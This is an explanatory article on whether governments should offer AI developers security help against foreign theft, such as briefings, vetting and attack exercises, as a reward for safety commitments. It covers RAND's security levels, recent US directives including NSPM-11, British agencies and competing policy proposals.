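# State security help for AI developers as a reward for cooperation

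## What governments can offer to protect an AI developer

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI systems that foreign governments would like to have. Security help means government assistance in protecting a developer from foreign theft, sabotage or infiltration. An agency might secretly brief a company on foreign hackers, warn it that a spy service is targeting it, or vet the people it wants to hire. Companies cannot easily buy this help, because much of it depends on files, legal powers and intercepted communications that only states have.

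Some people who work on AI policy have considered security help as a reward because a government can give it to one company and withhold it from another. The help would go only to cooperating developers, meaning those that have accepted the security or safety commitments that a government, or a coalition of governments, attaches to it. The United States already offers security partnerships to willing companies, including in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security. Whether the offer can also work as a reward depends on how much the help is worth to a developer and whether developers that refuse the commitments would get much the same protection anyway.

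### What a foreign state could take

The most obvious target for thieves is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief pays only the running cost. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. Even so, the report identifies at least one model, and arguably two, that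 had been among the most capable of their time and had leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and nobody has publicly tied either leak to a foreign state.

Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and one conversation can give an important one away. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cut the computing power needed by a factor of eight, so a state that had none of those methods and stole all of them would get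 as much from its chips as it would otherwise get from eight times as many. Real thieves would gain less, because they already know some of the methods and can read others in published papers.

Developers also have unreleased models that they are still testing or keep for their own researchers. A state that stole one would have a model more advanced than those on the market, possibly one not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests.

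In distillation, by contrast, the copier signs up as a customer, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers. The copier gets an imitation, often a good one in the areas it asked about, but it still has to supply a starting model and the computing power to train it. It also can't distil a model it can't query, so unreleased systems are protected from distillation for as long as they stay inside the company. To guard against distillation, a developer wants to know which customer accounts belong to a foreign laboratory, whereas to guard against theft it wants to know how a foreign service gets into networks and whom it is trying to recruit.

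### Two cases from 2026

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms in San Francisco. Employees had found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in a room where staff often discussed research and product plans, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, he was trying to record conversations, which are one way that training methods leak.

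The first court filings suggested that a foreign government was involved. In a memorandum that CBS News described in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors wrote that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged the engineer over WhatsApp to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. They said he had agreed but wanted his stock to vest first, and that he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after the arrest.

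By November that part of the case looked much weaker, after prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, prosecutors said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

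This is an allegation against an insider, and nobody has shown that a state was behind him. OpenAI found the device and identified its suspect without outside help before calling in the FBI. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later called protecting this technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping spying by foreign services, including spying through employees.

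The other case comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its risks to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. The company wrote in its filing with the US securities regulator that it had been, and expected to keep being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The filing also covers hackers working for states and outside pressure on staff to hand over sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

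Anthropic says that false applicants have already tried to get hired. Companies routinely list many risks in such documents, but most of the others are hypothetical. Anthropic does not say in that sentence who sent the applicants. US agencies have warned for years about North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities, largely to earn money for the regime, but a person with a forged CV could also be a private fraudster or a spy. A recruiter can often tell that a name is false, but finding out who is behind it is much harder without a government's records.

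### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 authors grade a developer's defences by the strongest attacker that they would probably stop.

- Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target in mind.
- SL3 stops organised cybercrime groups, and insiders who abuse their access.
- SL4 stops most of the standard operations of the leading cyber-capable institutions, in practice the big state intelligence services.
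- SL5 stops most of the operations to which the very best of those services give top priority.

These levels are expert judgements. RAND drew on interviews with 32 people, six of them government specialists in information security, and reported that they sometimes disagreed significantly. The levels are more useful as a common vocabulary than as a measure of which attacks a particular defence would withstand.

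The 2026 study extends the scale to training methods, adding five "insight" levels to the ones for weights. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue for government involvement at the top two insight levels. Level 3 already requires a formal insider-threat programme and a segmented network, which they think a company can probably manage while remaining recognisably a company. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard personnel vetting, a supply chain split up so that no supplier learns too much, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures, they write, "might not be achievable without governmental assistance or involvement".

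The "might" in that passage leaves open the possibility that companies can do it themselves. A rich company can pay contractors to build a shielded room, and it can forbid its staff to travel. But it cannot search an intelligence agency's records for an applicant's name, or learn from its own network logs about an attack method that a foreign service has so far used only on somebody else. The case for help is strongest where the company lacks information that the state already holds.

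### Who may see classified information

Much of that information is secret, which limits who can receive it. The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its disclosure would do to national security. To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust them with secrets of that level. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that document, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret document. A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can have access to classified information.

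This makes classified information awkward to use. Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted call that a foreign intelligence service is about to exploit a flaw in one make of network equipment. The agency tells everything to the developer's head of security, who has a clearance. But the engineer who would have to disconnect the equipment that night does not have one, and her boss is not allowed to tell her why it is urgent.

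Agencies get round this with a tear line, which is part of an intelligence report rewritten at a lower classification, or at none, to leave out whatever would reveal the source. In the example, readers might learn only that equipment of this make is at risk and that they should patch it by Friday. The engineer can act on that, but if the text is unclassified, so can anyone she forwards it to, which makes the warning harder to reserve for one company.

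### The forms of help

In a threat briefing, officials tell a developer which foreign intelligence services are interested in AI companies, what they want and how they usually break in. Withholding a classified briefing takes a government no effort, because people without clearances are already barred from attending. An unclassified briefing is also by invitation, but those who attend can talk about it afterwards.

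Victim notification is narrower and more urgent. A government warns one organisation that somebody has attacked it or is about to, for instance by telling it that one of its servers has been exchanging data with a machine that a foreign intelligence service controls. Although the intelligence behind the warning is often classified, the warning itself usually is not, because the recipient has to act quickly and may have nobody with a security clearance. A threat to withhold these warnings from an uncooperative developer is hard to believe, because the agency would have to let a foreign service rob a company on the agency's own soil of something it regards as important to national security.

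Personnel vetting means checking staff and applicants for ties, pressures or conduct that make them a security risk. Developers already do a good deal of this. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that watch for risks among its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Such hires bring experience but no longer have access to government files. A government can check a name against intelligence and police records that no private investigator can search. Those records may be classified even when the government's answer is only "we have a concern". A government can easily withhold this help, because no check happens unless an official agrees to it.

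In a joint attack exercise, a government team plays the role of a foreign intelligence service. With the developer's permission, the team tries to get into the developer's network or buildings, then reviews with the defenders what worked. Security firms also sell such exercises, so a government adds most when its team imitates techniques it knows from intelligence. Those techniques are likely to be classified, but the rest of the exercise need not be. Skilled teams are scarce, so a government that sends one to a cooperating developer will often have none left for another.

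Technical services are the most routine form of help. An agency may scan a company's systems for weaknesses, block connections to internet addresses it knows to be hostile, or examine machines after a break-in. The US National Security Agency already provides some of these services free to the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the US military. Most of the work is unclassified, although a list of hostile addresses may draw on secret sources. A government can withhold these services through eligibility rules, but a developer that doesn't qualify may lose little, because commercial firms offer substitutes for many of them.

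The state can help protect a data centre by checking the site, the building contractors and the imported equipment, advising on shielding and known sabotage methods, or helping to guard against intruders and drones. The advice may be classified. A government can refuse an uncooperative company anything beyond ordinary policing, though it could hardly tell the police to ignore a break-in at the company's data centre.

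Finally, joint research could address problems that nobody has solved well, such as building hardware that lets a developer use its weights but makes them very hard to copy. The partners can classify the work or publish it. A government can exclude a company from the project, but it cannot stop the company from reading published results.

### Briefings and published papers

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether the supplier can exclude people. A sandwich is a private good because only one person can eat it and the seller can withhold it. Street lighting is a public good because it shines on everyone who walks past and one walker does not use it up. Many people can share a club good, such as a subscription television channel, without using it up, but the supplier can exclude those who have not joined.

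A classified briefing is close to a pure club good. Telling a third developer how a foreign service breaks into networks doesn't make the information less useful to the first two, and the law restricts who else can receive it. RAND's two studies also give detailed advice on protecting weights and training methods, but they are on its website, where anyone can read them, including uncooperative developers and foreign intelligence officers. No developer will promise anything in return for that advice, however good it is.

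Security help alone gives a developer enough reason to join only if the security it would gain by joining outweighs the burden of the commitments. A secret briefing adds to that gain for as long as it stays secret, but a published paper does not, because it helps equally whether or not the developer joins.

Several other forms of help are less like club goods than briefings are. An attack team can visit only one developer at a time, and a vetting office can process only so many names a week, so every new member means a longer wait for the rest. A government can still exclude outsiders from these services, as a reward requires, but it cannot easily extend them to a large coalition. Adding members to briefings also has a drawback, since each additional listener is one more person who might leak.

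Clearance rules also can't stop some protection from reaching developers outside the group. A member that learns of a flaw in its network equipment may report it to the manufacturer if the tear line allows it. The manufacturer then issues a patch to all its customers, and a developer that stayed outside and made no commitments installs it a few weeks later.

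## US offers of security help from 2024 to 2026

Since October 2024, the US government has offered in writing to help AI developers defend against foreign spies. Joe Biden made the first offer, and Donald Trump replaced it with a more detailed one. Congress also told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend government networks, to write security guidance. None of the published texts makes the help conditional on a developer accepting a safety or security commitment.

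### The 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In its public part, he warned that foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI. He listed methods they had used before, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking. He made it US policy to protect companies and universities from those threats and, "as necessary, to provide appropriate Government assistance".

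The orders that accompanied that policy statement asked instead for work that could benefit developers without any agency contacting them. White House and intelligence staff had 90 days to recommend how US intelligence priorities could better cover foreign threats to American AI. Within 180 days, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies had to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investments had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques.

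In a fact sheet issued the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House made the stronger claim that NSM-25 directed agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". The memorandum's public text contains no such instruction. The instruction may be in the classified annex, or the White House may have presented the general policy on assistance as an order.

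Biden also wanted developers to let the government test their models. In NSM-25, he directed the AI Safety Institute, which was then the Commerce Department's testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. He also gave the NSA 120 days to build the capacity for classified tests of models' hacking ability. The public text did not link the tests to the security help, so a company could refuse them without weakening its claim to assistance.

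It is hard to tell how much help followed. The main agencies had to report to the president, not the public, on their work under the memorandum. The first reports were due on 21 July 2025, six months after Biden left office.

### The Action Plan and the AI Security Playbook

Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. It contained more than 90 policy recommendations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One was for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading American developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The recommendation described much the same help as NSM-25 had, and it did not oblige any agency to provide it.

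The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill that a group of members introduced in the U.S. Congress that June, would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", identify weaknesses at AI developers and data centres, and work out how to stop state-backed thieves. The agency would also have had to identify the levels of security, if any, that a developer could reach only with substantial government involvement. As part of that work, it would have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government environment, including staff vetting, clearances and counterintelligence.

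The NSA would have had to interview experts, visit developers and work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND. The agency would have had to deliver a progress report after 90 days and a final report, with a public version, after 270. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored the Senate's version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

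Supporters also got the playbook into the annual intelligence authorization bill. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, compared the bill's list of protections to a security officer's checklist and told its readers to expect a surge in demand for AI specialists with clearances.

The intelligence bill became law on 18 December 2025 as Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but by then its provision on AI security was much narrower. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA's director to develop "security guidance" against theft by hostile states. The guidance must cover weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would most help a rival, and ways to detect and recover from attacks. The section does not mention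 personnel vetting or the hypothetical government project, and it sets no deadline. The stand-alone bill had still not passed as of January 2026.

Section 6601 lets the director publish the guidance for everyone or write a classified version and show it only to companies he chooses, which would make that version a club good. He may also work with companies on the guidance and give them computing resources for it, but only if they volunteer.

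The NSA does not appear to have published the guidance by late July 2026. The AI items on its *News & Highlights* page then included a joint statement with allied cyber agencies and advice on using AI in industrial control systems, but no playbook. This is weak evidence, because the agency may have given a classified version to selected companies without announcing it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

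Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security three days before NSPM-11. The opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The later sections offer developers no specific help against theft. They deal mostly with the danger that criminals or hostile states will use capable models to break into other people's computers.

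The main new element for developers was a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government early. The NSA and other agencies had until 1 August to design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and to set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it before the public. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

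Developers get a little in return. Agencies may share their test results with them "as appropriate", and developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners. But giving officials early access to an unreleased model also creates a new risk for the developer, because one of those officials could be a spy. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property, and leaves the details to the agencies and the developers.

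The order also set up a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and developers that don't join also get the patches.

### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11: the partnerships

The fullest offer is in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It gives the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks". In April the White House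 had accused China of carrying out such attacks on US systems on an industrial scale, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

Section 4(c) lists what the partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint AI red-team exercises (mock attacks);
- assistance with personnel vetting;
- joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone";
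- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support similar to that for the Defense Industrial Base.

This list covers most of the forms of help described earlier, and the vetting and the support for data centres go well beyond the general "assistance" of NSM-25. However, the agencies "shall" develop partnerships that "may" include these items, so officials could meet the order with a few agreements that provide only briefings. "Joint AI red-team exercises" is also ambiguous, because red-teaming in AI companies often means trying to make a model misbehave, which does little to test whether a spy could get into the developer's network.

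The last item could matter most to a developer that does no military work. Section 4(c) allows agencies to give such a company support similar to the NSA's free services for military suppliers, and the agencies decide how similar it is.

Trump did not define "willing". A company might count as willing if it merely accepts the help. An agency could also draft an agreement requiring the company to report break-ins or limit who can access its model weights, and treat a company that won't sign as unwilling. Section 4(c) neither requires nor forbids such terms, so the agencies could make the partnerships a reward for cooperation without a new order from the president.

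The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the partnerships as voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and the firm asks whether taking part in the reserve will become, "formally or informally, an expectation of doing business" with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Joining the partnerships could become a similar expectation, particularly for developers that earn a lot from government contracts.

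Section 4(c) gives the FBI no task of its own, although Trump addressed the memorandum to its director, among others. This is a little odd, because the FBI leads counterintelligence investigations inside the United States, and OpenAI called the FBI when it found a recording device in its office. The bureau may still contribute, since part of it belongs to the intelligence community that the Director of National Intelligence oversees.

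Together, the two June documents contain both sides of a possible exchange. Developers can give the government early access to their models under the executive order, and the government can help protect developers under NSPM-11. The NSA's director has a leading role in both, because he decides which models are covered and his agency's AI Security Center helps build the partnerships. He would be well placed to offer better protection to developers that grant access. But neither document makes access or protection a condition of the other, and a developer could in principle accept the vetting and briefings while withholding its unreleased models.

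### Section 3(b): ending contracts, with exceptions

NSPM-11 does contain a penalty, which applies to government contracts. Under section 3(b), the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other relevant agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The clause also covers the company's work as a subcontractor.

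The policies in section 2 of the White House memorandum mostly concern the government's freedom to use what it buys. Companies must not be able to switch off, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The AI must not censor free speech or embed ideological bias. A developer could have poor security, publish nothing about its safety tests and refuse every outside evaluation without obviously breaching section 2, as long as the systems it sold to the government were reliable and under the government's control. It could also lose its contracts for limiting what the military may do with its model, even if its security were excellent. Many observers read the clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right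 and Leaves Unresolved*.

Section 3(b) also allows exceptions. An agency head can continue a relationship for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing".

So an agency can keep sharing threat intelligence with a company after ending its other contracts with that company. Whoever drafted the clause evidently thought the government might want to do this, which counts against the idea that it would readily cut off a developer that had displeased it. But the agency head has to justify the exception, and it expires. A company relying on it could lose the intelligence, and might well make concessions to keep it.

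Both readings assume that the government gives intelligence to the company, but section 3(b) does not specify the direction. A developer sees attacks on its own systems and attempts to misuse its models, and an agency might want an exception so that it can keep receiving reports of them. The exception would then protect the government's access to information more than the company's.

It is also unclear whether the penalty applies to the partnerships. Section 3(b) concerns contracts, and section 4(c) does not specify the legal form of a partnership. An agreement to exchange warnings, with no money involved, might not count as a contract that agencies must end. However, the exceptions mention threat intelligence, which suggests that the drafters thought some such arrangements would be at risk.

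### Section 7: no enforceable right

Under section 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government in court. US presidents routinely include this clause in their orders, and the executive order of 2 June also has it. Section 7(b) makes the whole memorandum subject to available funds.

The clause suits a government that wants to use help as a reward, because a developer that an agency turns away cannot use the memorandum as grounds to sue. It also makes it riskier for a developer to make a commitment in return. Suppose an agency promises to vet 500 of a company's researchers if the company moves its training work into an isolated facility. The company spends two years and a great deal of money on the facility, but the agency vets only 50 people before it runs out of staff. The company could not use NSPM-11 to make the agency vet the other 450. It would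 need a separate contract, if the agency were willing and legally able to sign one.

A later president can also withdraw the offer. Trump withdrew Biden's through section 3(f) of NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance, less than 20 months after Biden signed NSM-25. Developers had no say in the change, even if they had made plans based on the earlier assurance of assistance. In this case the replacement was more generous on paper, at least as far as the public texts show.

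### From orders to actual help

*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House fact sheet released with NSPM-11, says that the memorandum "offers new partnerships with willing private-sector companies", but it does not name the companies or set out terms. It also mentions agreements that the Department of War announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their models on the department's classified networks. Those companies would be natural first partners, since they already deal with the department on classified work. But the agreements are for supplying AI to the military, which a company can do without getting help to guard its own offices, staff or weights.

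The deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October. NSPM-11 does not require the agencies to announce a partnership, name the company or publish the terms, so a lack of announcements would not show that they had missed the deadline. A company might also prefer to keep a partnership quiet, because admitting that it needs help from an intelligence agency could worry customers abroad. The public can see only the order to build partnerships, which does not show that any developer has had an applicant vetted or received a warning in time to act on it.

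On 5 August 2026, Defense One reported that US officials and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Making models behave safely is different from protecting developers against spies, but the work gives developers and officials another reason to talk in private.

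Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme, in which the NSA has a key role (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An agency that wants access to every developer's models has a motive to offer something in return, and security help is an obvious option. It also has a reason not to refuse help to any developer, because a developer it refuses has less reason to grant access. As long as the list of participants is secret, outsiders cannot check whether developers that grant access get better protection.

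### What British agencies offer

Britain divides this work among three bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes advice on building AI systems securely and runs a free service that warns British organisations about signs of attack on their networks. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises on the security of buildings and staff and on approaches by foreign states, and publishes guidance for young technology companies. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests leading models by agreement with their developers and looks for ways around the safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

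The first two publish much of their advice on their websites, and the warning service is open to British organisations in general, so a developer doesn't have to promise anything to get either. The institute's work is closer to an exchange, since a developer grants access to its model and learns about weaknesses it can fix. Most of these weaknesses are in how the model responds to its users, and fixing them would not stop a spy from copying the weights.

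## Two policy views: reward cooperation or protect every leading developer

The US agencies setting up partnerships under NSPM-11 have to decide which developers to protect. They could reserve security help for developers that cooperate, or offer it to every developer whose models a foreign state would want to steal, even one that turns down the government's other requests.

People on both sides largely agree about why developers are poorly protected. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote in a submission for Trump's AI Action Plan that American developers are racing one another, and a company that spends enough on security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that spend less. So they all spend too little, even though the country would be safer if they spent more. The two sides disagree about what the government should ask for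 when it steps in.

### The case for an exchange

The Institute for Progress proposed that the government help companies build AI data centres faster if they accept security requirements. The government would designate "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could build data centres of at least five gigawatts, each needing as much electricity as several nuclear power plants supply. Officials would speed up permits, give builders priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers, and help finance power plants. A company that accepted would spend more on security but get its data centre sooner, so good security would no longer put it behind its competitors.

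The requirements would start from existing federal standards, including the top level of the Pentagon's cyber security scheme for contractors. The Institute thought these standards offered incomplete protection against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wanted the government to help companies directly with security design, staff screening and penetration testing. Companies would receive permits and power as a reward for meeting the requirements, and the security help would be a means of meeting them. If the government refused to vet a company's staff until the company met a very high standard, it might be withholding help the company needed to meet that standard.

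Zelikow, Cuéllar and two colleagues, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, also start from what companies need in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). They want leading developers to help governments work out what hostile states could do with advanced AI and build defences against it. That work would take researchers and computing time that companies would rather use for their products. A US president could compel companies to help under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry. Zelikow and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on "nationalization or blunt coercion" and would rather make partnership attractive.

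Zelikow and colleagues list what governments could offer, including long-term contracts, chips, building permits, electricity, easier immigration for staff, protection from some lawsuits and, near the end, security help. They write that governments know how to protect data, keep intruders out of buildings and vet people, and can run complex counterintelligence investigations "on their good days". They also argue that companies receiving special support should have duties in return and should not use the support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. That could become awkward if security help were the reward, because part of its appeal would be that competitors did not have it.

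Governments have good reason to make security help part of the reward for cooperation, because some of it is scarce. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), describes a team from the cyber agency CISA that spent eight months testing the defences of one federal agency. It also reports that government attack teams struggle to recruit and keep staff, and that CISA's team shrank in 2025. A government that cannot test every developer could reasonably start with the companies that have promised to fix whatever its team finds.

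An agency might also brief a developer on how a foreign service breaks into networks while that service is already reading the developer's email. The service would then learn which of its methods the Americans have discovered, and change them. The agency therefore has grounds to insist on decent network security and vetted recipients before it shares anything sensitive. The facility clearance is already a condition of this sort.

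Few people who want to protect every developer would object to that. The dispute is about commitments that have little to do with keeping the secret safe, such as letting outsiders test a model or publishing the results. Supporters of rewarding cooperation argue that a company has less reason to make these commitments if it can get the same briefings anyway.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American schemes that get companies to meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The schemes give companies reasons to improve security: penalties, and benefits that the overseer can take away. One of the researchers' designs for AI would authorise developers to supply federal agencies. A developer would write a security plan, an outside assessor would check its defences, and the government could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer failed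 to fix faults.

The same structure would suit security help offered as a reward. A company would opt in, and would lose its briefings if its standards fell. But Mitch and colleagues rate the authorisation scheme only "medium" for both the security it would achieve and likely compliance. Companies that don't want federal business would stay out, and very strict requirements would deter some of the others. Security help has the same limit, because companies will refuse it if an agency asks for more in return than its briefings and vetting are worth to them.

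The RAND report does not propose security help as a reward for cooperation. It puts threat intelligence, government attack exercises and assistance with vetting under a separate option, voluntary collaboration, which has no compliance scheme. It predicts that this option would produce the least security of the four it considers, because only the companies that choose to engage would improve, and only in some areas. The report offers collaboration to policymakers who think formal standards would burden the industry too much. An advocate of rewarding cooperation could instead take the prediction as a reason to attach commitments to the help.

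Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, comes closer to describing threat intelligence as a bargaining tool. In his analysis of NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations, under the heading "Manufacturing leverage", he starts from the government's dependence on models it cannot build. To influence the companies that build them, the government offers contracts, threat intelligence and help against distillation, and threatens to end its contracts with any that break its terms. It also brings in several rival suppliers quickly so that it does not depend on any one of them.

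In Nguyen's reading, the government mainly wants assurance that suppliers cannot disable its systems. A developer can give that assurance without improving its security or accepting safety tests. So even if security help gives officials leverage over developers, the officials may use it for something other than security or safety.

These sources therefore support parts of the case for exchange, but they mostly tie commitments to benefits other than security help. The Institute for Progress relies on permits and electric power, Zelikow and colleagues mainly on money and infrastructure, and the RAND authorisation scheme on access to federal customers. A government can refuse a building permit or a contract without leaving a developer open to theft, but withholding a warning about a foreign spy could do so.

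### The case for protecting every important developer

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study that introduced the five security levels, proposes a national effort to make the highest level achievable. He blames the same race between companies but puts more weight on who is harmed by an attack. If a foreign state hides a back door in an American model for use in a future war, the developer's profits are unaffected in peacetime. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for protection that the country has a strong reason to fund.

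On this view, a government should choose which developers to protect based on how much harm theft or sabotage would cause. Leaving an important developer exposed because it refused to publish a safety report would make little sense, since most of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the refusal.

Nevo's programme would take two to three years and cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and intelligence support. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. They would exploit unknown software flaws, attempt physical break-ins and use passwords as a rogue employee might. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI, send companies regular and emergency reports, and speed up security clearances for key staff. CISA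 and the Pentagon agency that handles much of the government's vetting would design screening for people with access to sensitive systems.

The government would also build data centres to the highest standard, starting with small pilots. The full-scale versions would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with companies would run them, much as they run the national laboratories.

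Nevo's plan leaves room for some conditions. He wants the United States to have the tools ready in case it needs them, and he leaves open whether it should require developers to use them, offer incentives or leave the choice to developers. Serious faults found in the attack exercises would have to be fixed quickly. But he selects systems for their strategic importance and doesn't require their owners to make safety commitments first.

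The case for wide coverage is stronger when several companies have models of similar ability, because a foreign intelligence service that wants such a model needs to steal from only one of them. If the government helps the cooperating developers and refuses the rest, it makes the rest easier targets by comparison. A company that rejects security commitments may also have the weakest defences, so the government would be withholding help where it could do the most good. The harm from a refusal depends partly on what else the thief could steal.

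Supporters of exchange can reasonably reply that if the state protects every developer for free, its help could replace private security spending instead of adding to it, because a developer can cut its own security budget and spend the money on training its next model. A government that occasionally refused help might also persuade a reluctant company to accept commitments, which would make both the company and the country safer, provided the company agreed before anyone stole from it.

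Another objection is that conditions could damage trust between developers and agencies, which was already low in 2026. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models: Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried the company itself, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the government's reason, which it described as a narrow way of getting round the safeguards. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, thinks officials and companies were improvising the rules and that the government's control looked punitive and arbitrary.

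A developer that has watched this may suspect that an offer of conditional help is another attempt to control it. It may work less closely with the agency and report fewer of the attacks and suspicious customers it sees. The agency would then have less information to pass on to other developers.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman's remedy is a permanent body in which officials and companies would share and analyse classified information. She would model it partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies, and make it part of the partnerships that NSPM-11 orders.

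For example, a developer might notice a group of accounts asking unusually skilled questions about making a virus more dangerous, and send the pattern to the centre without the customers' names. Analysts there could compare it with secret intelligence, find that it resembles a foreign weapons programme, and send the developer a tear line describing what else to look for. The developer would then adjust the software that blocks dangerous requests, and other developers could search for the same pattern.

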